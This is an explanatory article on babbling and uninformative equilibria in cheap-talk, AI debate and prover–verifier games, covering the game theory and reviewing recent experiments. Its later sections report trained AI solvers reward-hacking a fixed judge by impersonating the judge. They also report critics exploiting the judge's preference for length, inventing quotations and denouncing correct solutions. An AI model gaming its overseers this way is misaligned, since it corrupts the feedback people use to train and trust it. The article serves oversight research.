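# Babbling and uninformative equilibria in debate and prover–verifier games with learned judges

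## What is a babbling equilibrium, and why does one always exist?

A babbling equilibrium is an outcome of a communication game in which the speaker's messages are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the outcome can persist even where both would gain from informative messages. The idea comes from economics, where game theorists have studied it since the early 1980s as part of the theory of cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

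Babbling matters for artificial intelligence because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems are communication games. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In a prover–verifier game, a strong system tries to convince a weaker one that its answer is right. Supervisors hope the judge will reach better verdicts than it could unaided. Babbling would prevent this, and it is a greater concern when the judge is itself a model that learns from the arguments it reads.

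### A sender, a receiver and a hidden truth

The simplest communication game has two players. The sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, such as whether a mathematical claim is true or how able a job applicant is. Game theorists call this fact the state and assume both players know in advance how likely each state is. The sender sees the state and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action. In debate and prover–verifier games, the receiver is a judge and the action is a verdict.

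In a cheap-talk game, messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, so lying carries no penalty in itself. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, writes each player's payoff as a function of the state, the message and the action, and talk is cheap if the message drops out of that function. Messages can still affect payoffs by changing what the receiver does, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think that economists who dismiss all such talk have missed this. A misinformed receiver makes mistakes, and if the two players' interests are close enough, those mistakes hurt the sender too.

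Much communication is not cheap in this sense. A worker who earns a degree to impress employers has paid for the signal. Other messages prove what they claim. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least this well by playing, but she cannot prove that she plays no better.

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, considers two ways players might reach an equilibrium, by reasoning or by learning from repeated play. The experiments Crawford reviews favour learning. People facing a new game rarely reason as equilibrium requires, but almost all of them converge on some equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one, when they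 have clear precedents to learn from.

Finally, the posterior is the probability that a rational judge assigns to a claim after seeing the messages. If the claim had probability p beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the posterior after message m as

p × P(m | true) / (p × P(m | true) + (1 − p) × P(m | false)),

where P(m | true) is the chance that the sender sends m when the claim is true, and P(m | false) the chance that it sends m when the claim is false.

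### The existence proof

The proof takes two steps. First, suppose the sender picks its message in the same random way whatever the state. Then P(m | true) equals P(m | false), the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and the judge's posterior equals its prior, p. The verdict that was best before the message is still best after it, so ignoring the messages is a best response for the judge.

Now suppose that the judge gives the same verdict after every message. A message affects the sender's payoff only through the verdict, so every message earns the sender the same amount, and sending noise is a best response. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other, and together they form a Nash equilibrium.

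This argument doesn't depend on what the players want. It holds for enemies and, as Sobel points out, for players whose interests are identical. The only conditions are that messages don't directly affect payoffs, that the sender can send any message in any state, and that the judge has a best verdict when it ignores the messages, which is always true if the number of possible verdicts is finite. Equilibria are often hard to compute, but *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that finding one is trivial here, because revealing nothing is always an equilibrium.

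Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.7, and the judge scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The sender knows whether the claim is true but flips a fair coin to decide whether to say "true" or "false". The judge's posterior is 0.7 after either message, so it always answers "true" and scores 0.7 on average. This is an equilibrium even if the sender also scores 1 whenever the verdict is right, so that the two have no conflict of interest. Both would score 1 if the sender told the truth and the judge believed it, but neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If only the sender starts telling the truth, the judge still answers "true" every time and both still average 0.7. If only the judge starts following the messages, it is following a coin flip, and its average score falls to 0.5.

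Farrell and Rabin find babbling hard to take seriously as a prediction about people. In their example, a firm must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. If she has high ability and gets the demanding job, she earns 2 and the firm earns 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she earns 1 and the firm earns 3. Otherwise both earn nothing. If Sally tells the truth and the firm believes her, she averages 1.5 and the firm averages 2. In the babbling equilibrium, the firm gives her the undemanding job whatever she says, so she averages only 0.5 and the firm 1.5.

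Farrell and Rabin call that equilibrium "absurd" because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Without such a reason, they do not treat "my ability is high" as noise. This seems right about people, but the argument relies on a shared language rather than the game's incentives. It therefore gives less reason to dismiss the equilibrium when a judge must learn what messages mean from the games it plays.

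### Four kinds of uninformative play

Four situations in which messages don't help the judge are easy to confuse. They have different causes, and one is not an equilibrium. The claim that is true with probability 0.7 can illustrate all four, and the judge scores 0.7 in each.

The coin-flipping sender is babbling in the strict sense: the messages are noise and the judge ignores them.

A sender who says "true" in every state conveys just as little as one who sends noise, and game theorists call this pooling. Unlike noise, pooling leaves the judge's belief after hearing "false" undefined, because the sender never sends that message and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A stricter notion that is often used, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires the receiver to respond sensibly to its beliefs even after an unexpected message. Further refinements limit what those beliefs can be, and they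 can eliminate many equilibria when messages directly affect payoffs. They don't have this effect on cheap talk because, as Sobel explains, players can reproduce any cheap-talk outcome with strategies that use every message, so no message is unexpected.

The argument that a babbling equilibrium always exists depends on messages being cheap talk, and it can fail when senders have proof. Suppose a claim has probability 0.3, so an unaided judge rejects it, and a sender with a true claim holds a proof that nobody could produce for a false one. A judge who sees the proof must believe the claim, so a sender who wants acceptance will show it. Babbling is then not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

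Sometimes the sender reports honestly, but the judge ignores the reports and always answers "true". The verdicts are the same as under babbling, but this is not an equilibrium, because the judge could raise its score from 0.7 to 1 by using the reports. Under babbling, the judge can't improve its score this way because the reports carry no information.

In the least obvious case, messages change the judge's beliefs but not its answer. Suppose the sender says "the case is strong" with probability 4/7 when the claim is true and 1/3 when it is false, and otherwise says "the case is weak". The judge's posterior that the claim is true is 0.8 after the first message and 0.6 after the second. Both are above one half, so the judge answers "true" either way and still scores 0.7. This can be an equilibrium even when the sender wants acceptance whether or not the claim is true, because both messages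 lead to acceptance.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) propose a collaborative form of debate. They mistakenly state that it strictly lowers the judge's error whenever the messages have positive mutual information with the answer, meaning that the messages reveal something about it. The strong-or-weak messages are a counterexample. They have positive mutual information with the answer, but the judge's error stays at 0.3 because information can improve a verdict only if it sometimes changes it, and these messages never do.

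Definitions of babbling vary. In *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025) call an equilibrium babbling whenever the receiver's action does not depend on the message, which includes the strong-or-weak case. Sobel's definition also requires the messages to be independent of the state. It helps to reserve "babbling equilibrium" for Sobel's narrower sense and use "uninformative outcome" for any verdict no more accurate than the judge's best guess without the messages.

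### How much can a biased sender say?

Babbling is always available. Whether anything better exists alongside it depends on how far the players' interests agree.

Kamada and Siththaranjan consider two possible verdicts and assume that neither player is ever indifferent between them. They show that messages can affect the verdict in equilibrium only if both players prefer acceptance in some state and both prefer rejection in another. A sender who wants acceptance in every state doesn't meet this condition, so its messages can't affect the verdict. If some messages made acceptance likelier than others, this sender would use only the most effective ones, whether its claim was true or false.

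When the receiver can choose from a range of actions, partly shared interests with the sender allow partial communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the classic result, and *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the standard example. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses a number a and loses (θ − a)², so it wants to match the state. The sender loses (θ + b − a)², so it wants a to exceed θ by a fixed bias b.

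Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium if the sender has any positive bias b. If the receiver took the sender's number at face value, the sender would add b. If the receiver subtracted b to correct for this, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Vague reports can still be an equilibrium. Suppose the sender says only "low" when θ is below some cut c and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best reply is the middle of the interval, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". For the sender to have no reason to misreport on either side of the cut, it must be indifferent between the two replies when θ is exactly c. Its favourite number in that state, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

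At b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and a sender at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. A similar calculation for three intervals puts the first cut at 1/3 − 4b, which is positive only when b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. A bias of 0.1 therefore permits at most two intervals. As b rises, the cut between "low" and "high" moves down until it reaches zero at b = 1/4. Babbling is the only equilibrium when b is 1/4 or more.

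Under babbling, the receiver always picks 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, about 0.083. With two intervals at b = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.031. The sender's average loss is the receiver's plus b² in every equilibrium, so both players prefer the two-interval equilibrium. Babbling is still an equilibrium, as it is at every value of b, including b = 0, where the players agree completely and honest reporting would bring the loss to zero.

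Sobel and Crawford assumed that players coordinate on the most informative equilibrium when they showed that the receiver does better as interests converge. Wolitzky describes a later criterion for choosing between equilibria, "no incentive to separate", which rules out an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would prefer to reveal that state if it could. At b = 0.1, that sender wants the receiver to choose 0.1. The receiver chooses 0.5 under babbling and would choose 0 after a credible confession. Since 0 is closer to 0.1, babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium passes because the receiver chooses 0.15, which is closer still. One can defend the criterion by adding a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous, and requiring that higher states bring higher messages and higher messages bring higher actions. These extra assumptions about how people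 talk give a reason to expect one equilibrium over another, but they don't affect the proof that a babbling equilibrium exists.

### Consultancy, prover–verifier games and debate

Overseers use games like these when they cannot check an AI system's answers themselves. They may use the verdict to decide whether to rely on an answer, or as the reward in training. Both uses require the messages to give the judge new information. If the judge in the earlier example answers "true" every time, training on its verdicts rewards the 30% of claims that are false as much as the rest, and the AI system learns to agree with what the judge already believed.

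In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the experiments in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time, so the judge can learn only from the content of the argument, not from which answer the consultant backs. In some versions the judge may also ask questions. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate.

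A prover–verifier game has a more capable, untrusted prover, which tries to get its answer accepted, and a less capable, trusted verifier, which gives the verdict. The designer wants two properties. Completeness means that some prover can get every true claim accepted, and soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted. A verifier that accepts everything is complete but unsound, and one that rejects everything is sound but incomplete. A verifier that cannot tell true claims from false ones unaided therefore cannot have both properties if it ignores the prover. Listening to the prover is not enough either, because a prover rewarded only for acceptance wants the verdict "true" in every state, so its unsupported word should carry no weight. Whether the verifier can achieve both properties therefore depends on what it can check. In practice, the verifier is often also a model in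 training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) alternates between training the models that write solutions out for the verifier and training the verifier to score them against known answers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate game, in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements before a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues' case rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. They also recognise that the judge must have something to verify. For example, agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

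In debate, the zero-sum conflict is between the two debaters. Wolitzky notes that when a sender and a receiver have exactly opposed interests, no cheap-talk equilibrium gives either of them a higher payoff than babbling. That result does not apply to debate, because the judge is not one of the opposed parties. One standard way to get the truth from two senders does not apply either. The receiver compares their reports and, if they differ, chooses an action that is bad for both senders, which can sometimes keep them honest. A zero-sum debate has no such action, because whatever hurts one debater helps the other.

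Messages in real debates can inform judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between AI models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If real, such a fall would leave the judge worse off than under babbling. A rational receiver can always ignore the messages and, as Kamada and Siththaranjan observe, never does worse in equilibrium than it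 would under babbling, but actual judges can be misled.

None of this settles whether debate also has a babbling equilibrium, which matters because debate's designers judge it by all of its equilibria. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth in *all* Nash equilibria of the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful only if the answering system is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. A single equilibrium in which the debaters babble and the answers are no better than guesses would fail that standard. Chen and colleagues argue that competitive debate has such an equilibrium because they regard it as a form of cheap talk.

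## Does debate before a fixed judge have uninformative equilibria?

In Chen and colleagues' argument, the judge is a player that chooses how to respond to the debaters. A fixed judge instead turns transcripts into verdicts by the same rule throughout training, whatever the debaters do. If that rule rewards true arguments, babbling is no longer an equilibrium.

### The debate game with two players

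In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, each agent maximises its own chance of winning the judge's verdict. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The debate serves only to train the agents, so after training a user can take an agent's answer without running the rest of the debate.

Suppose a fixed judge picks the first debater with probability J(t) after reading transcript t. The first debater's payoff is J(t) and the second's is 1 − J(t). What the debaters say determines their payoffs through a rule that neither they nor the judge can change, much as moves determine the score in a board game. Irving and colleagues make the same comparison, describing a program that learns Go by playing against itself as being in a debate whose judge is the rules of Go. Debate before a fixed judge is therefore not cheap talk, and the proof that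 babbling is always an equilibrium doesn't apply, because this game has no listener who chooses a best reply.

Debate before a fixed judge has two players with exactly opposed interests. If the possible statements and the number of turns are finite, the game has a value v by John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. This means that the first debater has a strategy, possibly a random one, that wins with probability at least v against any opponent, and the second has a strategy that keeps any opponent's probability of winning to at most v.

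Every Nash equilibrium of such a game gives the first debater the same chance of winning. Let W(x, y) be that chance when the first debater plays x and the second plays y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Since x is a best response to y, W(x, y) is at least W(x′, y). The second debater wants W to be low and y′ is its best response to x′, so W(x′, y) is at least W(x′, y′). Hence W(x, y) is at least W(x′, y′), and swapping the equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal.

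This matters most when researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge is then correct exactly when the honest debater wins, so its accuracy is the same in every equilibrium. Either all the equilibria are uninformative or none are. Unlike players in a cheap-talk game, the debaters therefore can't end up in a bad equilibrium when a better one exists.

Equal chances of winning are less informative when debaters choose their own answers. If the game treats the two alike, each wins half the time in equilibrium, whether both tell the truth or both lie. Ruling out lies requires an honest strategy that wins at least half the time against every opponent and more than half against any that gives a false answer. If a debater lied even occasionally, its opponent could use this strategy to win more than half the time. No equilibrium strategy in a symmetric game allows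 that, so both debaters would answer truthfully in every equilibrium. This condition is one way to make precise Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether it holds depends on the judge's rule as well as the debaters' skill.

Some rules meet this condition. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two agents debate how many prime numbers there are up to some very large x. One agent, Alice, states the total and the count up to x/2, which together give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality, yet Alice beats a competent opponent exactly when her total is correct. Irving and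 colleagues prove a similar result for every problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. The theorem shows that a suitable judge exists for each of these problems, but not that a person or a language model judges that way.

### Three fixed judges

Even if all equilibria are equally accurate, that accuracy can be low. Suppose there are two possible answers, each equally likely to be right, so an unaided judge is correct half the time. An honest debater defends the right answer, and a dishonest one defends the wrong answer. Each can rely on the best evidence it can find or on emphatic assertion. The table gives made-up probabilities that the honest debater wins before three judges.

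| Honest debater uses | Dishonest debater uses | Judge that checks evidence | Judge that ignores the debate | Judge swayed by emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Evidence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Evidence | Emphasis | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Emphasis | Evidence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Emphasis | Emphasis | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the judge that checks evidence, the honest debater does better by producing evidence whatever its opponent does, and the dishonest debater does better with emphasis. The only equilibrium has an accuracy of 0.8. If both debaters were making empty assertions, the honest one could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 by producing evidence.

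A judge that ignores the debate makes every pair of strategies an equilibrium, because nothing either debater does affects its chances of winning. Babbling and perfect honesty are both equilibria, and the verdict is a coin flip in each. Training can't improve the debaters, since every strategy earns the same expected reward.

The judge swayed by emphasis is right 90% of the time when both debaters stick to evidence. But the dishonest debater can cut that to 20% by switching to emphasis, and the honest one then has to switch too. The only equilibrium is for both to use emphasis, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Because there is no better equilibrium, this result is not a coordination failure. Holding the judge fixed therefore solves the coordination problem only if its rule still responds to truth when both debaters are trying as hard as they can to win.

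Human judges have some exploitable habits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each judge one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, fallacies or sheer length, whether it was arguing for the culprit or an innocent suspect. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but no single device had a statistically significant effect. The average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller, because the study kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, although training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

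### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues tested their game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six, or four in a harder version. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

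Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from four or six pixels picked at random from the non-blank part of the image. They then held it fixed during the debates. The debaters were not trained. They chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, a search that approximates the best possible play against the judge's rule.

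When shown random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. With debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Part of the gain comes from an easier task, because the judge chose among ten digits without debate and between only two with it. A second version of the game allows a fairer comparison, because the dishonest debater didn't have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong digits. The honest side still won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

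This judge's verdicts depended on the truth because it had learned from correctly labelled images, but some lies still succeeded. These were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have had ink.

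They chose not to train the judge and the debaters together. They wrote that joint training would be a particularly bad test of debate because it assumes that someone knows the truth during the game, and debate is meant to work without that assumption.

### Judges reading debates from untrained debaters

Later experiments used language instead of pixels. In the simplest ones, neither the debaters nor the judge is trained, so the results show how the judge's existing decision rule responds to arguments that nobody has optimised against it.

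Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker models to judge whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model criticised or endorsed the solution. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only from the solution's proposer. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Judges scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three pairings of models, and there was no significant difference in two others.

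Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In one of the two failures, the share of correct verdicts that rested on such checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example in which the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table of checks in which it wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for zero, and it accepted the solution.

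These judges were fixed in that nobody updated them, but a language model's rule also depends on its instructions. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. The minimax argument doesn't apply to this game either, because the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win.

Carro and colleagues' comparison of human and AI judges also involved no training, and each person judged only one debate, so people could not adapt from one debate to the next. Results for the larger AI judges were mixed, but debate cut the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about chance. In another test, they instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, so the same debates can inform one fixed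 judge and mislead another.

### Debaters trained against a frozen judge

Training puts much more pressure on a judge's rule. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early positive result. Its judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, and was never trained on transcripts from the debaters in training. As those debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy on questions about short stories rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

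Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's reward comes from another model's verdicts. This training risks reward hacking, where the model learns to get favourable verdicts without doing the task. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the same model played a solver and a critic, and the judge voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for overlong or badly formatted text. The judge stayed fixed throughout training, so this is close to the two-player game described above.

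Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although its weights had not changed. A fixed judge can behave very differently on transcripts unlike those it handled well at the start.

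The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when rewards came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. They consider it more important that accuracy held up after its peak, since developers can't tell when to stop training if there are no known answers.

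This success depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. With a limit, the critic still objected to trivial ambiguities in the problems, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because it earned more reward for attacking them. When they weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply then made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

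A critic can make the judge's verdicts less accurate without making the solver's answers worse. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems before a fixed, weaker judge. The critic learned to denounce every solution in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, yet the share of correct solutions kept rising. The post reports only one run of each kind, but the result makes sense. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 42.5% of the time, whereas accepting everything would be right 70% of the time. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the solver has a reason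 to be right. Training can therefore be useful even when the outcome is uninformative, as defined by the accuracy of verdicts.

It is less clear how much the critic needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) approximated the minimax calculation without training. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured solutions that a fixed judge still scored highly after the most damaging critiques. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but favouring the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Selecting among 50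 samples is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference.

### Why not leave the judge fixed?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something prevents it. Debate was meant to prevent this, but accuracy collapsed in their early runs without a limit on the critic's output. A limit helps, but a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

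A stronger judge would also help, though perhaps only for a while. Wells and colleagues repeated their experiment with a judge as capable as the debaters. It also came to reject correct solutions more often, but the increase was slower and smaller.

The other remedy is to keep training the judge. In the table above, a judge swayed by emphasis could learn from labelled debates that emphasis doesn't indicate who is right, and give more weight to evidence. A fixed judge cannot make that correction. But a judge that adapts to the debaters is a third player in the game, and its best response to debaters who babble is to ignore them.

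## What changes when the judge learns from the debates it judges?

A learned judge revises its rule as the debaters change what they say. If its trainers reward it for correct verdicts and training works perfectly, the judge ends up with the most accurate rule available against the debaters it faces. This rule is a best response, like that of the receiver in a cheap-talk game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests modelling a judge who asks questions as a "chance" player with a fixed strategy. That works for a fixed judge but not for a learned one, whose behaviour depends on what the debaters do.

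When the judge is a third player, the existence proof still shows that a babbling equilibrium exists. The judge gains nothing by listening to debaters who send only noise, and the debaters have no reason to send anything else if the judge ignores them.

This proof shows that the game has a bad equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out good ones. Under some conditions that are easy to meet by accident, the game has no good equilibria.

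### Why unchecked debate cannot improve the verdict

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, one of which is right, and one debater argues for each. Assume that:

- the debaters know the same things;
- each wants the judge to choose its own answer, whether or not that answer is right;
- each can make the same statements whichever answer is right;
- the truth affects the verdict only through what the debaters say.

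In any equilibrium, the debaters take the judge's rule as given. When A is right, they play a zero-sum game in which the transcript determines each debater's chance of winning. When B is right, they play the same game, because they can make the same statements and the same transcripts lead to the same verdicts. By the argument about fixed judges, every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a player the same chance of winning. The debater for A therefore wins with the same probability v whether A is right or wrong.

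If A is right with probability p, the judge's accuracy is

v × p + (1 − v) × (1 − p).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the accuracy of the judge's best guess without the debate. Every equilibrium is therefore uninformative in outcome, even when the debaters don't babble.

When p is 0.7, a judge that best-responds must choose A every time, though the messages may still shift its confidence, as the strong-or-weak messages did. When p is 0.5, the messages cannot shift even its confidence, because any message that moved its posterior away from one half would let it beat 50%. The messages are therefore independent of the truth in every equilibrium.

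For example, suppose that the two answers are equally likely and the judge can't look up sources. Early in training, the debater with the right answer cites a source in 80% of debates, and its opponent does so in 40%. A judge that sides with whoever cites a source, and flips a coin if both or neither do, is right 70% of the time. But a debater can cite a source whether or not one exists. Once both debaters learn to cite one every time, the judge is right only 50% of the time. The judge can look for another cue, but any cue that either side can produce at will becomes uninformative once both learn to use it every time.

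The derivation holds however the judge chose its rule, so it also covers fixed judges. The fixed judges that did better than chance did so because the available messages depended on the truth. In the image experiment, for example, debaters could reveal only pixels that were actually in the image.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study a closely related model in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. They assume that both debaters know which arguments are available, and define each side's chance of winning in a given situation as the value of a zero-sum game over those arguments. If the same arguments are available in every situation, each side's chance of winning never changes. They focus instead on cases where the truth restricts what each side can argue.

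The derivation also strengthens Chen and colleagues' claim that competitive debate always has a babbling equilibrium. They assert in their proof that the debaters' best strategies leave the messages independent of the truth. Under the four conditions, this can happen because the debaters face the same game whichever answer is right, so they can play it the same way. Chen and colleagues present their result as a worst case and suggest that debate helped in some experiments because the players reached an informative equilibrium. But no equilibrium improves the verdict under the four conditions, so at least one condition must have failed in those experiments.

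The pattern of results fits this explanation. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has beaten consultancy in experiments where it brought out evidence from a passage the judge couldn't see, while gains in mathematics, coding and logic have been smaller. A debater can give a genuine quotation only if the passage contains it.

### One prover and more than two verdicts

With one prover, the same result follows from the earlier point about biased senders. A prover that always wants acceptance sends only the messages most likely to win it, so it gets true and false claims accepted equally often. Wolitzky (2024) lists this game among those in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

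The result depends on there being only two verdicts. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study senders whose preferences don't depend on the truth in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*. In equilibrium, every message that such a sender uses must give it the same payoff, so with two verdicts every message has the same chance of acceptance. If there is a third verdict, different messages can lead to different verdicts and still give the sender the same payoff.

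In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, with equal probability, and the lawmaker wants to be at least 75% sure before passing either. The think tank earns 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and nothing otherwise. It always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good, and also recommends it a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is therefore right 75% of the time, so the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If the lawmaker follows that recommendation half the time, the think tank earns 1 on average, the same as from recommending reform 1. The lawmaker learns something useful, because a recommendation of reform 1 is always right.

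This equilibrium looks fragile because the think tank must recommend reform 2 at different rates depending on which reform is good, even though it doesn't care which one is. Wolitzky warns that slight private preferences between the options might determine its messages instead. A model in training could easily have such preferences.

### Evidence that a prover cannot fake

A debater can break the third condition if it has proof that would not exist if its answer were wrong. Suppose a program passes zero, one, two or three of three tests, with each number equally likely. The prover can show the judge any test the program passes, cannot fake a pass, and wants the judge to estimate as many passes as possible. If every prover stayed silent, the judge would estimate 1.5. Provers with two or three passes would do better by showing them. The judge would then take silence to mean zero or one pass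 and estimate 0.5, so a prover with one pass would show it too. Only a prover with no passes stays silent, and the judge can infer from silence that the program passed none.

Economists call this process unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Unraveling requires a sceptical judge that assumes the worst about whatever the prover leaves out. In 1986, Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can replace some of this scepticism. A judge that takes proven statements at face value still reaches the right decision if, whenever it is about to make a mistake, some party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts that support it.

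Unraveling can also stop partway. Suppose half of the provers never ran the tests and have nothing to show. A silent prover may then have no results to hide. If provers with no passes or one pass also stay silent, the judge's estimate after silence is about 1.17, higher than a prover with one pass would get by showing it. Provers with two or three passes still show them. *Strategic Argumentation* describes a similar pattern, in which a persuader who can conceal information slants reports in its own favour without suppressing everything. A critic with access to the same results could prevent this by showing the failed tests.

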